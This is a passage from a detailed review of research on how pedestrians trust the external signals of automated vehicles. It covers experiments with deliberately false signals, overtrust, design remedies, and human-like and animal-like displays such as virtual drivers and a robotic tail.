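Once people have learned a signal, they also interpret its absence. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, an unlit signal drew participants' attention to the car not yielding. This is useful if every car has the signal, but if only some do, a pedestrian may hesitate in front of an older car that is stopping.

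*Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles* (2023) tested whether putting a front brake light on some vehicles changes how pedestrians respond to vehicles without one. Participants watched videos of traffic, and different groups saw different proportions of vehicles with the light. The proportion affected how willing people were to cross in front of vehicles without the light, whether or not those vehicles were yielding. Whether it made them more or less willing depended on the vehicle's distance, so the experiment does not show a general loss of trust in vehicles without the light.

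Familiarity with the type of vehicle may matter as well. In another video experiment, *The Prevalence of Automated Vehicles (with eHMIs) May Influence Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, people decided to cross earlier in front of whichever type was more common, automated or human-driven. Pedestrians may therefore become more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles because they meet more of them, and researchers who follow people as these vehicles spread could easily attribute the change to the signal. Eisele (2025), in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, adds that people differ considerably in how they adapt as signals become more common.

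## Can a signal make pedestrians trust a vehicle too much?

A car travelling at 30 km/h from 39 metres away reaches the pedestrian in 4.7 seconds if it does not brake, whatever its display shows. Crossing a lane about four metres wide takes roughly three seconds at a normal walking pace. Someone who hesitates for more than 1.7 seconds and then steps out will still be in the road when the car arrives.

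For part of that time, a car that is going to stop moves exactly like one that is not. At the rate used for early braking in Braunschweig, a car needs 20 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so it can keep its full speed for the first 19 metres, or 2.3 seconds, and still stop just short of the pedestrian. A signal is most informative during those 2.3 seconds, because pedestrians cannot yet tell from the car's movement whether it will stop. For the same reason, they cannot yet check whether the signal is right.

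Anyone who steps out at that point is relying on the signal alone. To find out how many people do so, researchers have made signals fail on purpose, mostly in simulators and on video, where no one can get hurt.

### One fault in twelve crossings

The distance and speed above come from an experiment by Holländer and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study of overtrust between pedestrians and automated vehicles. Eighteen people aged 18 to 80 wore headsets and walked along a virtual pavement until a waste container forced them onto the road. A banknote in the middle of the street gave them another reason to step out. As they reached the container, a car appeared. It displayed a green person if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not. The researchers had explained both symbols to the participants.

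Each participant did the crossing task 12 times. In the ninth crossing, the display was wrong for nine people, half of the participants. Some of them saw the green person on a car that drove on, and the others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped. All nine stayed out of the road, and there were no collisions.

The people who saw the green person must have given more weight to the car's movement than to its display. But those who saw the yellow hand obeyed it and waited in front of a stationary car. In the other 207 crossings, everyone followed the display.

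Timing may explain why nobody walked in front of the moving car. Those who crossed entered the road an average of 13.25 seconds after the trial began. Even allowing for the three-metre walk to the container, most of them had probably waited until the car had stopped or nearly stopped, when a false signal could hardly endanger them.

The averages for each crossing show that trust in the display, confidence in the vehicle and felt safety all dropped sharply in the ninth crossing and recovered in the tenth. The paper's statistical test does not show this because it compared the two groups over all 12 crossings. The group that saw the fault gave the higher ratings, with an average confidence in the vehicle of 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.56 in the group whose display was always right.

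Seven of the nine people who had seen the fault said yes when asked at the end whether the car had behaved as they expected. Holländer and colleagues consider this a possible sign of overtrust. The participants may also have been judging the car as a whole, which had behaved as expected 11 times out of 12.

### A false signal after eighteen true ones

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) gave people more practice with a signal and much less time to check it. Sixty students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, stood beside a one-lane road in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. Cars came round a blind bend at 30 mph. The researchers explained in the consent form that a lit band on a car meant it was giving way, and that an unlit car might or might not stop.

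Cars that gave way began braking 43 or 33 metres from the pedestrian. In three-quarters of these approaches, a white band around the car pulsed. The researchers had made it brighter after some people missed it in pilot tests. The band always came on one second before braking began for half of the participants and one second after for the other half.

In the first 36 trials, each person saw 18 truthful signals. In the 37th, the band began pulsing when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived 2.8 seconds later. After 12 more ordinary trials, the same thing happened in the 50th. The table shows how many people were in the road as the car passed.

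| | Light before braking (28 people) | Light after braking (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| Second false signal | 0 | 5 (20%) |

Before the first false signal, the same 53 people had each met 12 unlit cars that did not stop, and only four were ever in the road as one passed. The falsely lit car moved the same way as those cars, so the light must have drawn people into the road. Nearly everyone had walked to the edge of the road and stopped. About a third then set off as soon as the band lit up, and some of them noticed their mistake and began stepping back roughly two seconds later.

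People in the road were not always hit, because the car left more than a metre free on either side of the lane. Lee and colleagues report that about 30 per cent of people collided with it.

The researchers excluded seven of the 60 participants for walking in front of the car in more than a third of the trials in which it did not stop, which left 53. Excluding them makes people look more careful in front of unlit cars than the whole group was, but the researchers report generally similar results for all 60.

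Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the false signal to mislead more people in the group used to an early light, but the groups did not differ at the first false signal. The false light came on at 38 metres for everyone. The published speeds imply that the early group was used to seeing the light come on at about 46 or 56 metres, and the late group at about 21 or 31. The false light therefore came on closer than usual for the early group, leaving them less time than they were used to, and farther away than usual for the late group, so the equal results do not prove that timing is irrelevant.

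Nobody in the early group was in the road at the second false signal, a significant difference from the late group. The researchers suggest that the early group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing, while the late group had too little time to check and still benefit from the signal. This may partly explain the difference, but both groups stepped out later after the first fault than before it. The researchers say the result needs replication.

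When the signal was truthful, people trusted the car more with the light than without it, felt less at risk and stepped out earlier. People stepped out soonest with the early light, which benefited them most when the signal was right, but the same behaviour put a third of them in front of a moving car when it was wrong.

### A false signal on video

Two years before their test-track experiment, the Braunschweig researchers tested a false signal online. Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people short animated videos of a small car and a bus approaching at 30 km/h in a space shared by pedestrians and vehicles. The vehicle either braked or kept its speed. It had no light, a steady light meaning it was driving itself, or a pulsing light meaning it would give way. The researchers had explained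 the lights beforehand.

Each video ended with the vehicle 11 metres away, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to cross at that moment.

| | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Car keeps its speed | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus brakes | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus keeps its speed | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

A vehicle that keeps its speed covers those last 11 metres in 1.3 seconds. With the false signal, people were almost as willing to cross in front of it as in front of a braking vehicle with no light. The false signal also raised felt safety, from 2.37 to 3.58 for the car and from 2.37 to 3.73 for the bus. (One sentence in the paper describes the ratings for the car as lower with the pulsing light, but the averages are clearly higher.)

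Participants also rated how much they would trust the vehicle to stop for them. Trust averaged 4.38 with the pulsing light and 2.74 with no light. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between vehicles that braked and vehicles that did not. If a signal raises trust equally whether it is true or false, it does not help people tell whether the vehicle will stop. Braking did help, since trust averaged 4.27 when the vehicle braked and 2.46 when it did not.

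Reactions varied widely. When the signal was false, people who said the light had helped them decide were usually the most willing to cross (a correlation of 0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus). Willingness to cross was only weakly related to how much the vehicle's movement had helped them. The average of about 3.5 therefore combines people who believed the light with others who paid little attention to it, a split much like the one in Leeds.

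Dey and colleagues found that when a real car's signal contradicted its movement, people relied on the movement. Videos may exaggerate the danger, because people judge speed and distance less well on a small screen and a mistake can't hurt them. But people also act on a light alone around real vehicles, as the seven people did in Braunschweig when they stepped out before the van braked.

### Do older people trust a faulty signal more?

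Most participants in the studies described so far were young. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 people aged 23 to 38 with 17 aged 65 to 77. The participants watched real footage of a BMW approaching at 15 km/h in a car park, with a light signal added to its windscreen, and imagined wanting to walk across an empty parking space.

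Participants rated their trust in the signal three times on a 12-item scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 4.75 after an explanation of the lights and 5.32 after 18 encounters in which the signal was always right. After another 18 encounters, six of them with a wrong signal, trust fell to 4.04. Participants' rating of how safe they felt fell from 5.69 to 4.22.

The older group trusted the signal more, averaging 5.17 over the three ratings compared with 4.29 in the younger group. They also felt safer. Trust fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but the younger people's opinion of the signal's usefulness fell more steeply. After a third of the signals had been wrong, the older people still had a relatively good opinion of the signal. Hensch and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that older users of an automated decision aid were slower to adjust their trust when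 it failed.

The faults in this experiment were milder than those in Leeds. In one kind, the light signalled that the pedestrian could cross, but the car drove straight past the parking space and never entered the pedestrian's path. In the other, the car turned into the space while displaying only the steady light for automated driving. No participant saw a car keep driving towards them while signalling that it would stop. The results show how people judge an unreliable signal, but not whether such a signal would make older people more likely to walk out in front of a car.

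They also conflict with the street evidence from Vienna and Switzerland, where older people responded less favourably than younger ones. This may be because participants in the car park study sat at a screen and could reread the explanation of the lights. On the street, older people may not see a signal in time or know what it means, in which case they cannot trust it too much. Lee, Madigan and colleagues have since tested older pedestrians in a virtual street at night in *Crossing in the dark*, because much of the earlier research focused on younger people.

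### How quickly trust returns

Trust usually recovers after a single fault. Holländer and colleagues found that it had recovered by the next crossing. In the Leeds study, trust dropped to between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10 at the false signals. It rose immediately after the first one, but not to its previous level. Over the following 12 trials, people who were used to the early light trusted lit cars significantly less than before the fault. The decline in the other group was not quite significant.

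Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, asked whether an intent display helps people calibrate their trust and cross safely. According to Hensch and colleagues' summary, trust declined only temporarily after a single malfunction, and Faas and colleagues concluded that people keep revising their trust as they gain experience. Repeated faults do more damage. After six faults in the Chemnitz car park, trust was significantly lower than before people had experienced the signal in use.

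There is a good argument for adding intent to a status message. A vehicle displays its status light on every approach, whether or not it is going to stop, so the light cannot help a pedestrian tell dangerous approaches from safe ones. It can only raise or lower her trust in all of them. If the vehicle also signals its intent to stop, a pedestrian who knows the signal can treat its absence as a warning. The danger is that people may act on the signal when it is wrong.

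Part of the rapid recovery in trust may come from how researchers measure it. In Leeds, people rated the statement "I trust the behavior and appearance of the automated vehicle" after each trial. Someone who has just been hit by a simulated car will give that car a low rating. If the next car stops properly, a higher rating may reflect that encounter rather than renewed trust in the technology.

If trust does return so quickly, people probably regain it faster than the evidence justifies. By the 37th trial in Leeds, one signal in 19 had been false. At that rate, signals will be right six times in a row about 72 per cent of the time ((18/19)^6). The six truthful signals that followed were therefore weak evidence that the fault would not recur, and it did recur.

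After a fault, people's crossing behavior and their reported trust can recover at different speeds. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, people soon crossed in front of the car as they had before, though they still trusted it less. In Leeds, reported trust came back almost at once, but people continued to wait longer before stepping out. Researchers need to measure both to know whether a fault has made anyone more careful.

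### Are these experiments too pessimistic?

One objection is that real signals will fail far less often than those in the experiments, because no manufacturer would put such an unreliable device on the road. The experimenters made the signal wrong in one of 12 crossings, two of 26 lit approaches, or six of 18 encounters.

Rarer faults would cause less harm, but people might be less prepared for them. Suppose a signal is false once in 100,000 encounters and 36 per cent of people act on it, as in Leeds. A fleet that meets ten million pedestrians in a year would give 100 false signals, and 36 people would step out in front of a car that was not slowing. The number would be higher if years of truthful signals made people more careless. No experiment has tested whether they would, since an hour in a simulator cannot reproduce years of experience.

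By the usual definition, those pedestrians would not necessarily be trusting the signal too much either. Someone who believes a signal that is right 99,999 times out of 100,000 has judged its reliability well. She would still do well to look at the car, because a glance takes only a second and a false signal could kill her. How much checking is sensible depends on the stakes as well as the signal's reliability.

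The objection also leaves out correct signals that pedestrians misinterpret. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car may correctly signal that it is giving way, but to another pedestrian or at a crossing farther down the road. Anyone nearer to the car who thinks the signal is meant for them is in the same position as the people in their experiment, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Truthful signals also misled people on the two-lane virtual road, because one car stopped and signalled while the car in the next lane kept going. Both situations could be much more common than broken displays.

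A stronger reply is that a real automated vehicle would react to the person in the road, whereas the simulated one drove on. A car braking hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 mph. When a pedestrian stepped out one second after the false light, the car was about 25 metres away, so it would have had roughly one second to detect her and begin braking. A shorter distance or a wet road would leave it no time. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expect automatic emergency braking to reduce the harm, depending on how early the vehicle can predict that someone will step out.

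Human drivers also mislead pedestrians, for example by flashing their headlights at someone else or waving a person across without checking the next lane. In the Leeds study of familiar signals, flashing headlights were involved in far more collisions than the new light band. A fair test would compare a false signal from an automated vehicle with one from a human driver in the same situation, but Kaleefathullah and colleagues did not include this comparison. Their 36 per cent figure therefore shows that signals can mislead people, but not that they do so more than drivers do. However, a software error could be worse than a single driver's mistake because it could make every car of the same model give the same false signal.

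The laboratory conditions in Leeds also favoured misuse because participants knew what the light meant, could hardly overlook it, and had no engine or tyre sounds to warn them. Designers who make signals more conspicuous to increase trust will increase both the help from correct signals and the harm from wrong ones. Both effects are smaller when a signal is easy to miss, like the displays in Nottingham.

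### How designers could limit misuse

The simplest remedy is to turn the signal on only when the vehicle is already braking. Pedestrians can then check the signal against the vehicle's movement. A lamp wired to the brakes also cannot light up on a car that is keeping its speed, which rules out the type of fault that Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested. However, pedestrians get the message later and step out later.

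Protecting pedestrians depends on making the connection between braking and the light hard to break, and delaying the light in software is not enough. The late-light group in Leeds always saw the band after braking had begun, until a fault broke that connection. A third of them were in the road at the first false signal.

Even if the message "I am braking" were always accurate, people would still take it as a promise to give way. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* found that people rated their experience with this message no differently from their experience with an explicit message of intent. Designers who only ask people which signal they like would therefore not discover that one of them is misleading. Eisele concludes more broadly that signals should match what pedestrians expect, because a mismatch can lead to misinterpretation.

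Another approach is to show whom the message is for. *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2020) describes a video study of two such designs. In both, a bumper display showed that the car would give way. One design added a windscreen display of the pedestrian's detected location, and the other added a progress bar that showed when and where the car would stop. A pedestrian standing nearer to the car than the stopping point could in principle see that it would stop beyond her, but she would have to read a more complicated display in the few seconds available.

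*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes proposals to connect the signals of different vehicles on roads with several lanes. A car would display that it was giving way only after confirming that nearby vehicles would also stop. This could prevent pedestrians from responding to an accurate signal in one lane by walking in front of a car in the next. It would not work with ordinary cars that cannot communicate with the automated car, unless the automated car could judge from its own sensors whether they were slowing.

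Designers can also signal that the car will not stop. In a video study with 25 people, *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* compared a car without a display with two designs, one that signalled explicitly that the car would not yield and one that did so implicitly. Both worked better than no display. If the implicit signal is a dark display, a lamp failure will keep people on the pavement. The yellow hand in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues led to a similar error, in which people waited needlessly in front of a stationary car. Designers can't prevent every fault, but they can choose displays whose most likely faults make people wait.

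Early braking can also limit misuse, because it shortens the time in which a pedestrian has only the light to judge by. If a 30 km/h car starts braking at 39 metres, just as its signal comes on, the 2.3-second gap between the two disappears, though people still need some time to notice that the car is slowing. Trust was higher when Lau and colleagues paired early braking with the pulsing light. Holländer's doctoral thesis likewise recommends that external signals combine explicit messages with cues from the vehicle's movement.

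Kaleefathullah and colleagues also recommend educating pedestrians, who could learn that a signal may be meant for someone else or refer to a crossing farther along the road. Experience can teach the same caution, and apparently did for the 28 people who were used to the early light, but 10 of them first walked in front of a simulated car.

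## Do human-like and animal-like signals raise trust when there is no driver?

Some designers put a smile, a pair of eyes or a virtual driver on an automated vehicle to replace the human driver. Others borrow from animals, whose movements people can often interpret without a shared language. How much these signals can add depends partly on what pedestrians got from human drivers.

### What a driver's presence gives a pedestrian

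Drivers and pedestrians seldom signal to each other. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched 701 encounters at six crossing places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. About 4 per cent of drivers made a hand gesture, and fewer than 1 per cent hooted or flashed their lights. About 6 per cent of pedestrians gestured. The observers stopped recording eye contact after a pilot study because they could not tell reliably when it had happened, but 27 per cent of the pedestrians they questioned after the encounters said they had used it to show that they meant to cross.

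Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, similarly found from video of busy traffic that eye contact played no major role and that the vehicles' movement mattered more.

People nevertheless believe they rely on the driver's eyes. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 357 people online. Two-thirds said they tried to make eye contact with drivers when crossing without traffic lights, and 79 per cent thought pedestrians could make eye contact through a windscreen. Participants then saw photographs of a car from 5 to 30 metres away, in nine kinds of light. In 71 per cent of answers in one experiment, they could not tell whether anyone was in the driving seat. In 87 per cent of answers in the other, they could not tell where the driver was looking. When they named a direction, they were right only 60 per cent of the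 time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Afterwards, only 53 per cent thought eye contact through a windscreen was possible.

At 20 mph, a car covers 30 metres in just over three seconds. AlAdawy and colleagues argue that most pedestrians must therefore have decided whether to cross before they can see the driver at all. They suggest that people notice the car slowing, and later credit a look that they never exchanged. A photograph on a home computer may show less than a pedestrian sees outdoors, though, and someone waiting for a crawling car can look in from much closer. (Even at 5 metres, 60 per cent of answers were that the driver's gaze was impossible to make out.)

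Eye contact clearly affects how safe pedestrians feel when they can see it. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) showed 1,835 people animated videos of a car approaching at about 13 km/h. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross, which was 50 per cent of the time when the driver was looking at them and 31 per cent when he was not. The car's movement had more influence than eye contact. The researchers also made eye contact easier to notice by zooming in on the car and telling participants beforehand that some drivers would look at them.

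These findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues watched roads with a 50 km/h limit, and they caution that people may communicate more at lower speeds or when neither side knows who should go first. A substitute for the driver's gaze would therefore be most useful on slow vehicles at short range, where pedestrians could see it.

### Attentive, distracted and absent drivers

In *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested how a driver's presence and attention affect pedestrians' decisions to cross. Twenty people aged 18 to 33 wore a headset and chose whether to cross a virtual road between two cars travelling at 30 km/h. The driver of the second car was watching the road, looking at a phone or absent. The researchers removed the car's windows so that reflections would not hide the driver.

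The size of the gap between the cars significantly affected whether people crossed, but the driver did not. Effects on timing were tiny. With no driver, people reached the far side with 0.08 seconds less to spare. According to the paper's abstract, people set off sooner when the driver was distracted, but the detailed results show this only when the car did not stop.

People's feelings differed much more. The researchers later showed participants pictures of the three conditions and asked for ratings from 1 to 7.

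| | Attentive driver | No driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| How safe crossing would be | 5.69 | 3.98 | 3.02 |
| How able they felt to cross | 5.61 | 5.03 | 4.55 |

(The published statistics imply more than 500 ratings, although 20 people rating three pictures would give only 60. The gap of 1.7 points in felt safety is wide enough to stand out even so.)

A distracted driver reassured people no more than an empty seat did, so people evidently valued a sign that somebody was paying attention. An awareness message could in principle provide that sign without a human. The experiment provides little evidence about trust, because participants rated their trust in automated vehicles in general only once, rather than separately for each driver.

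Onkhar and colleagues describe a hidden-driver study with real cars that found the same mismatch between feeling and behaviour. The 65 pedestrians felt safer when the driver made eye contact than when he read a newspaper or the windows were blacked out, but they did not set off at significantly different times.

A 2026 shuttle study in Chemnitz compared simulated automated, manual and remote driving. According to idw's press release, the first results show no significant difference between the modes in how people experienced the encounter. Participants generally found the encounter safe, comfortable and efficient, and felt free to make their own decisions.

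This preliminary result cannot prove that the modes were equivalent. It may also depend on how convincing participants found the simulated modes, and it concerns safety and comfort more than trust. But it does not support the idea that pedestrians need a driver to feel at ease with a shuttle.

### Why a human face might help

Human-like signals might raise trust because pedestrians have been reading faces since infancy and people tend to apply social rules to machines. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier, 2023) cites experiments in which people were polite to computers and readily treated them as teammates. If trust works the same way, a vehicle that seems to look at someone and nod might earn some of the trust that a courteous driver would.

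There are two main objections to human-like signals. A figure that is almost human can seem eerie, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley. And facial expressions evolved for communication between people, so pedestrians may not readily understand from one that a car will stop.

*Ghost on the Windshield* (2022) tested the second point. Thirty people saw a virtual man or woman make one of seven expressions while looking either straight at them or slightly to their right. They imagined this character on the windscreen of an approaching automated car and chose whether to cross, without having been told what the expressions meant. The table shows how often people made the choice the designers intended when the character looked straight at them.

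| Expression | Intended meaning | Intended choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nod | The car will give way | 96.3% |
| Smile | The car will give way | 76.0% |
| Puffed cheeks | The car is driving on as normal | 86.8% |
| Neutral face | The car is driving on as normal | 82.3% |
| Angry face | The car will not give way | 96.2% |
| Surprised face | The car will not give way | 99.7% |
| Shake of the head | The car will not give way | 99.7% |

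The smile did much worse than the nod, even though a separate group had identified it correctly 99.6 per cent of the time in a preliminary test. Designers of external signals have often used a smile to show that a car will stop. The researchers suggest that a smile can express friendliness without meaning that the car will give way, while a nod normally means agreement.

Some errors were more harmful than others. Someone who doubts a smile loses a few seconds, but people chose to cross in front of a car that was not going to stop in about 13 per cent of trials with puffed cheeks and 18 per cent with a neutral face. People also responded almost identically when the character was looking to their right, apparently at somebody else. The researchers count this as a success because two people standing together would both get the message, but it would be dangerous if the car were stopping only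 for the other person.

A virtual human can evidently convey intent to untrained people if it nods. But the participants never saw a car, and the researchers did not ask whether they would trust one, so the study does not show whether the nod makes people trust the vehicle more.

### Trust in eyes and virtual drivers

The few results on trust are mixed. In a small virtual-reality study by Chang and colleagues, summarised by Onkhar and colleagues, 15 people made correct decisions sooner and felt safer when a car's artificial eyes looked at them. But Löcken and colleagues compared five kinds of signal and found virtual eyes the least trustworthy. In a study by Furuya and colleagues, 25 of 26 people preferred a virtual driver who looked at them to one who stared ahead or to an empty seat. But according to *Ghost on the Windshield*, the direction of that driver's gaze had no effect on how safe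 they felt or how efficiently they crossed.

Bonneviot and colleagues provide the largest comparison. They surveyed 731 adults online about an automated vehicle with no signal and about three designs:

- LED bands on the front of the vehicle displayed arrows, a pedestrian symbol and a countdown.
- A virtual driver called Alfy appeared on the windscreen in a chauffeur's cap. He spoke, smiled, raised a hand in greeting when the vehicle detected a pedestrian, and opened his arms when it was safe to cross.
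- Connected poles stood every five metres along the road, with traffic lights for both sides. They could detect pedestrians and stop a vehicle if something went wrong.

Participants watched short illustrated videos and rated what they would feel and do. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 6, except satisfaction, which runs from 1 to 10.

| | No signal | LED bands | Virtual driver | Roadside poles |
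|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the vehicle would stop | 3.36 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Distrust | 4.31 | 3.74 | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| Felt safety | 3.27 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 4.02 |
| Would cross before the vehicle had stopped | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| Satisfaction | – | 6.43 | 6.19 | 6.35 |

All three designs raised trust. Compared with no signal, the virtual driver raised it by 0.64 points, or about 0.48 standard deviations, and the LED bands raised it by 0.52 points, or 0.39 standard deviations. As in the survey by Marcus and colleagues, however, everyone rated the vehicle with no signal before the others, which probably enlarged the gains.

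Participants rated the virtual driver only 0.12 points higher for trust than the LED bands. With 731 participants, that difference is statistically significant, but it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Human likeness may not be the cause, since the two designs also differed in their wording, gestures and use of a voice. When participants ranked the designs for trust instead of rating them, the poles came first and the virtual driver last. They were also slightly less satisfied with the virtual driver than with the LED bands. In Nottingham, participants liked the cartoon face best, but it did not raise trust more than a car icon with words.

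The survey gives a rough idea of how much of a driver's contribution a signal can restore. When asked about ordinary cars, participants averaged 2.91 on whether they usually started crossing before the car had stopped. For an automated vehicle with no signal the figure was 2.32, and any of the three designs closed about half of the gap. The virtual driver did this no better than the lights. (The comparison is loose, because the first question concerned people's habits and the others concerned an imagined encounter.)

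The human-like signal did not keep people from trusting too much either. In a second scene, another car overtook the stopped vehicle and the signals warned people not to cross. Willingness to cross still averaged 3.35 with the virtual driver, close to the middle of the scale, and 3.46 with the LED bands. Bonneviot and colleagues interpret this as overtrust.

### A tail on a car and on a delivery robot

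For *TailCue*, Li and colleagues took inspiration from animals because pets form bonds with people, and robotic pets with tails have encouraged people to interact with them. They chose a tail over ears or eyes because people can see it from farther away. The tail had seven segments under synthetic fur, and two motors pulled wires to move it.

The researchers surveyed work on animals and robots to decide how a tail should express each of six basic emotions. They chose a high, wide and fast wag for happiness, for example, and a low tremble for fear. The animal research was inconsistent. Some authors interpret rapid flicking of a cat's tail as anxiety and others as a prelude to aggression, and gentle swaying can mean relaxation or mild stress.

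The 21 participants, with an average age of 26, watched videos of four scenes:

- A delivery robot asks a passer-by in a university building to press a lift button.
- A delivery robot stuck at the entrance asks a passer-by to move the object that is trapping it.
- A car wants to reverse into the place where a pedestrian is standing, two metres behind it.
- A car wants to change lanes, and the participant is driving another vehicle.

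None of these four scenes involves crossing the road, and only one puts a pedestrian near a moving car. Participants watched 28 clips, which showed each scene once with a text message and once with each of the six tail movements. After each clip, they named the emotion they thought the vehicle was expressing and rated their trust on the same two statements as in *eHMI for All*.

Participants named the intended emotion in 167 of 588 trials, or 28.4 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent expected from guessing among seven answers. But the total includes 84 text clips, for which the correct answer was "neutral", and participants recognised neutral more easily than the emotions. If they got every text clip right, they identified the tail's emotion in 83 of 504 trials, or 16.5 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. The true figure for the tail is between that and 33 per cent, which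 assumes they got every text clip wrong.

The tail did not significantly raise trust, but the kind of encounter affected it. Trust averaged 3.32 out of 5 for the trapped robot and 3.28 for the robot at the lift, both significantly higher than the 2.89 for the car changing lanes. This does not necessarily mean that people find robots more trustworthy than cars. Pressing a lift button exposes nobody to harm, so little is at stake if the robot is unreliable.

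The study compared the tail only with text, so it shows that the tail was not detectably better than words, but not whether it is better than no signal. Participants had also read a description of each scene that gave the vehicle's intent, so the tail could add a mood but hardly any information about that intent. The study could also have missed a modest gain, because with 21 people even a simple paired comparison has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.64 standard deviations or more.

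### Other signals borrowed from animals

*Enhancing Pedestrian Comprehension Through a Bio-Motion eHMI Design for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result with moving dots. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can recognise a moving body from a few points of light at its joints. The researchers animated the joints of a big cat, which the paper calls both a leopard and a cheetah. To signal that a moving car was giving way, the display showed the cat running, pawing the ground and bowing.

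Thirty-two Chinese participants aged 18 to 26 watched online clips of a vehicle with the dots, with text or with no display. They trusted the dots significantly more than the text. Both displays helped them recognise what the vehicle intended, and the dots did this no better than the text, but the dots were much better at showing whether the vehicle was stopping, starting or driving on. An animal that visibly slows down shows this almost directly, so the higher trust may have come from the extra information as much as from the resemblance to an animal.

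The clips had no street in the background, so nothing could distract participants from the dots. As in the simulator studies, participants saw all three versions in turn.

Other animal-like designs have been less successful or have no trust results. Oudshoorn, de Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Bio-inspired intent communication for automated vehicles*, showed 1,141 people online videos of cars that used posture, gesture or body colour as animals do. Participants found conventional signals more intuitive, although colour worked well as a warning that the car would not give way. *Shape-Changing Interfaces as eHMIs* (2021) describes six designs in which part of the car's body changes shape. A focus group thought they were a promising way to communicate intent intuitively, but this is a judgement about understanding, not trust.

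### Would a tail work if there were a driver?

Li and colleagues suggest that animal-like elements alone may not increase trust because there is no human driver. This is a conjecture, since none of their clips showed a vehicle with a driver. Testing it would require comparing cars with and without a visible driver, each with and without a tail. They would be right if the tail raised trust only when there was a driver. If it raised trust in neither case, the problem would be the tail itself rather than the missing driver.

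The limited evidence points against them. Shi and colleagues' dots raised trust with no driver present, as did the light bands in *eHMI for All* and in the week-long study by Colley and colleagues. Signals in general do not need a driver to raise trust, so if tails do, the reason must be specific to tails.

A related explanation is that drivers are accountable. They can go to prison for hitting someone, which gives pedestrians a reason to trust them that a display can't provide. Before designing their signals, Bonneviot and colleagues interviewed 42 people about what would help them trust automated vehicles. One wanted a legal status that would protect pedestrians, and another wanted roadside equipment that could stop a car that had failed to notice someone. Yet in the survey that followed, poles that could do this earned about the same trust as the virtual driver, which could only communicate.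 In Chemnitz, a remote operator made no significant difference to people's experience, though participants may not have thought about who would be liable. None of these studies compared participants who were told who would be responsible for a collision with participants who weren't, so the effect of accountability on trust remains a guess.

*TailCue* provides some evidence for the distraction explanation. Li and colleagues write that many participants found the tail drew too much attention, and they doubt that it suits situations such as crossing a road. But only nine people left meaningful comments, four of which mentioned distraction, and the researchers measured neither gaze nor reaction time. Distraction is a good reason not to use a wagging tail at a crossing, but it does not explain well why the tail did not raise trust among people sitting at home with nothing else to watch.

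Poor understanding fits the results better. People could seldom tell what the tail was expressing, and in Nottingham the hardest display to read also earned little trust. However, the happy tail made the vehicle significantly easier to understand than the sad or scared one (3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.01 and 3.02), but trust did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether people trusted the vehicle more in the clips whose emotion they recognised.

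Even perfect recognition might not have been enough, because the emotion a vehicle displays doesn't show what it intends to do. Nearly everyone recognised the smile in *Ghost on the Windshield*, but people declined to cross in about a quarter of the trials. A pedestrian behind a reversing car needs to know whether it will wait for her to move, and she can't learn that from a display of happiness. Five of the nine people who commented on *TailCue* said the tail helped when its emotion suited the scene, which suggests they used it to confirm a message they already had.

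The clearest difference between the tail and the dots is that the cat acted out stopping and giving way, while the tail acted out moods. A tail could also signal intent, for instance by lifting only when the car was about to stop, but pedestrians would have to learn the code, as they do with a light band.

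## Do external signals change how people treat delivery robots?

A delivery robot carries food or parcels along the pavement at roughly walking pace. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, observed a robot made by Kiwibot that weighed about 15 kg and had a top speed of 6.4 km/h. At that speed it has about 24 joules of kinetic energy. A 1.5-tonne car travelling at 30 km/h has about 52,000 joules, about 2,000 times as much. Someone who misjudges the robot risks a bruise or a fall, but is unlikely to be killed.

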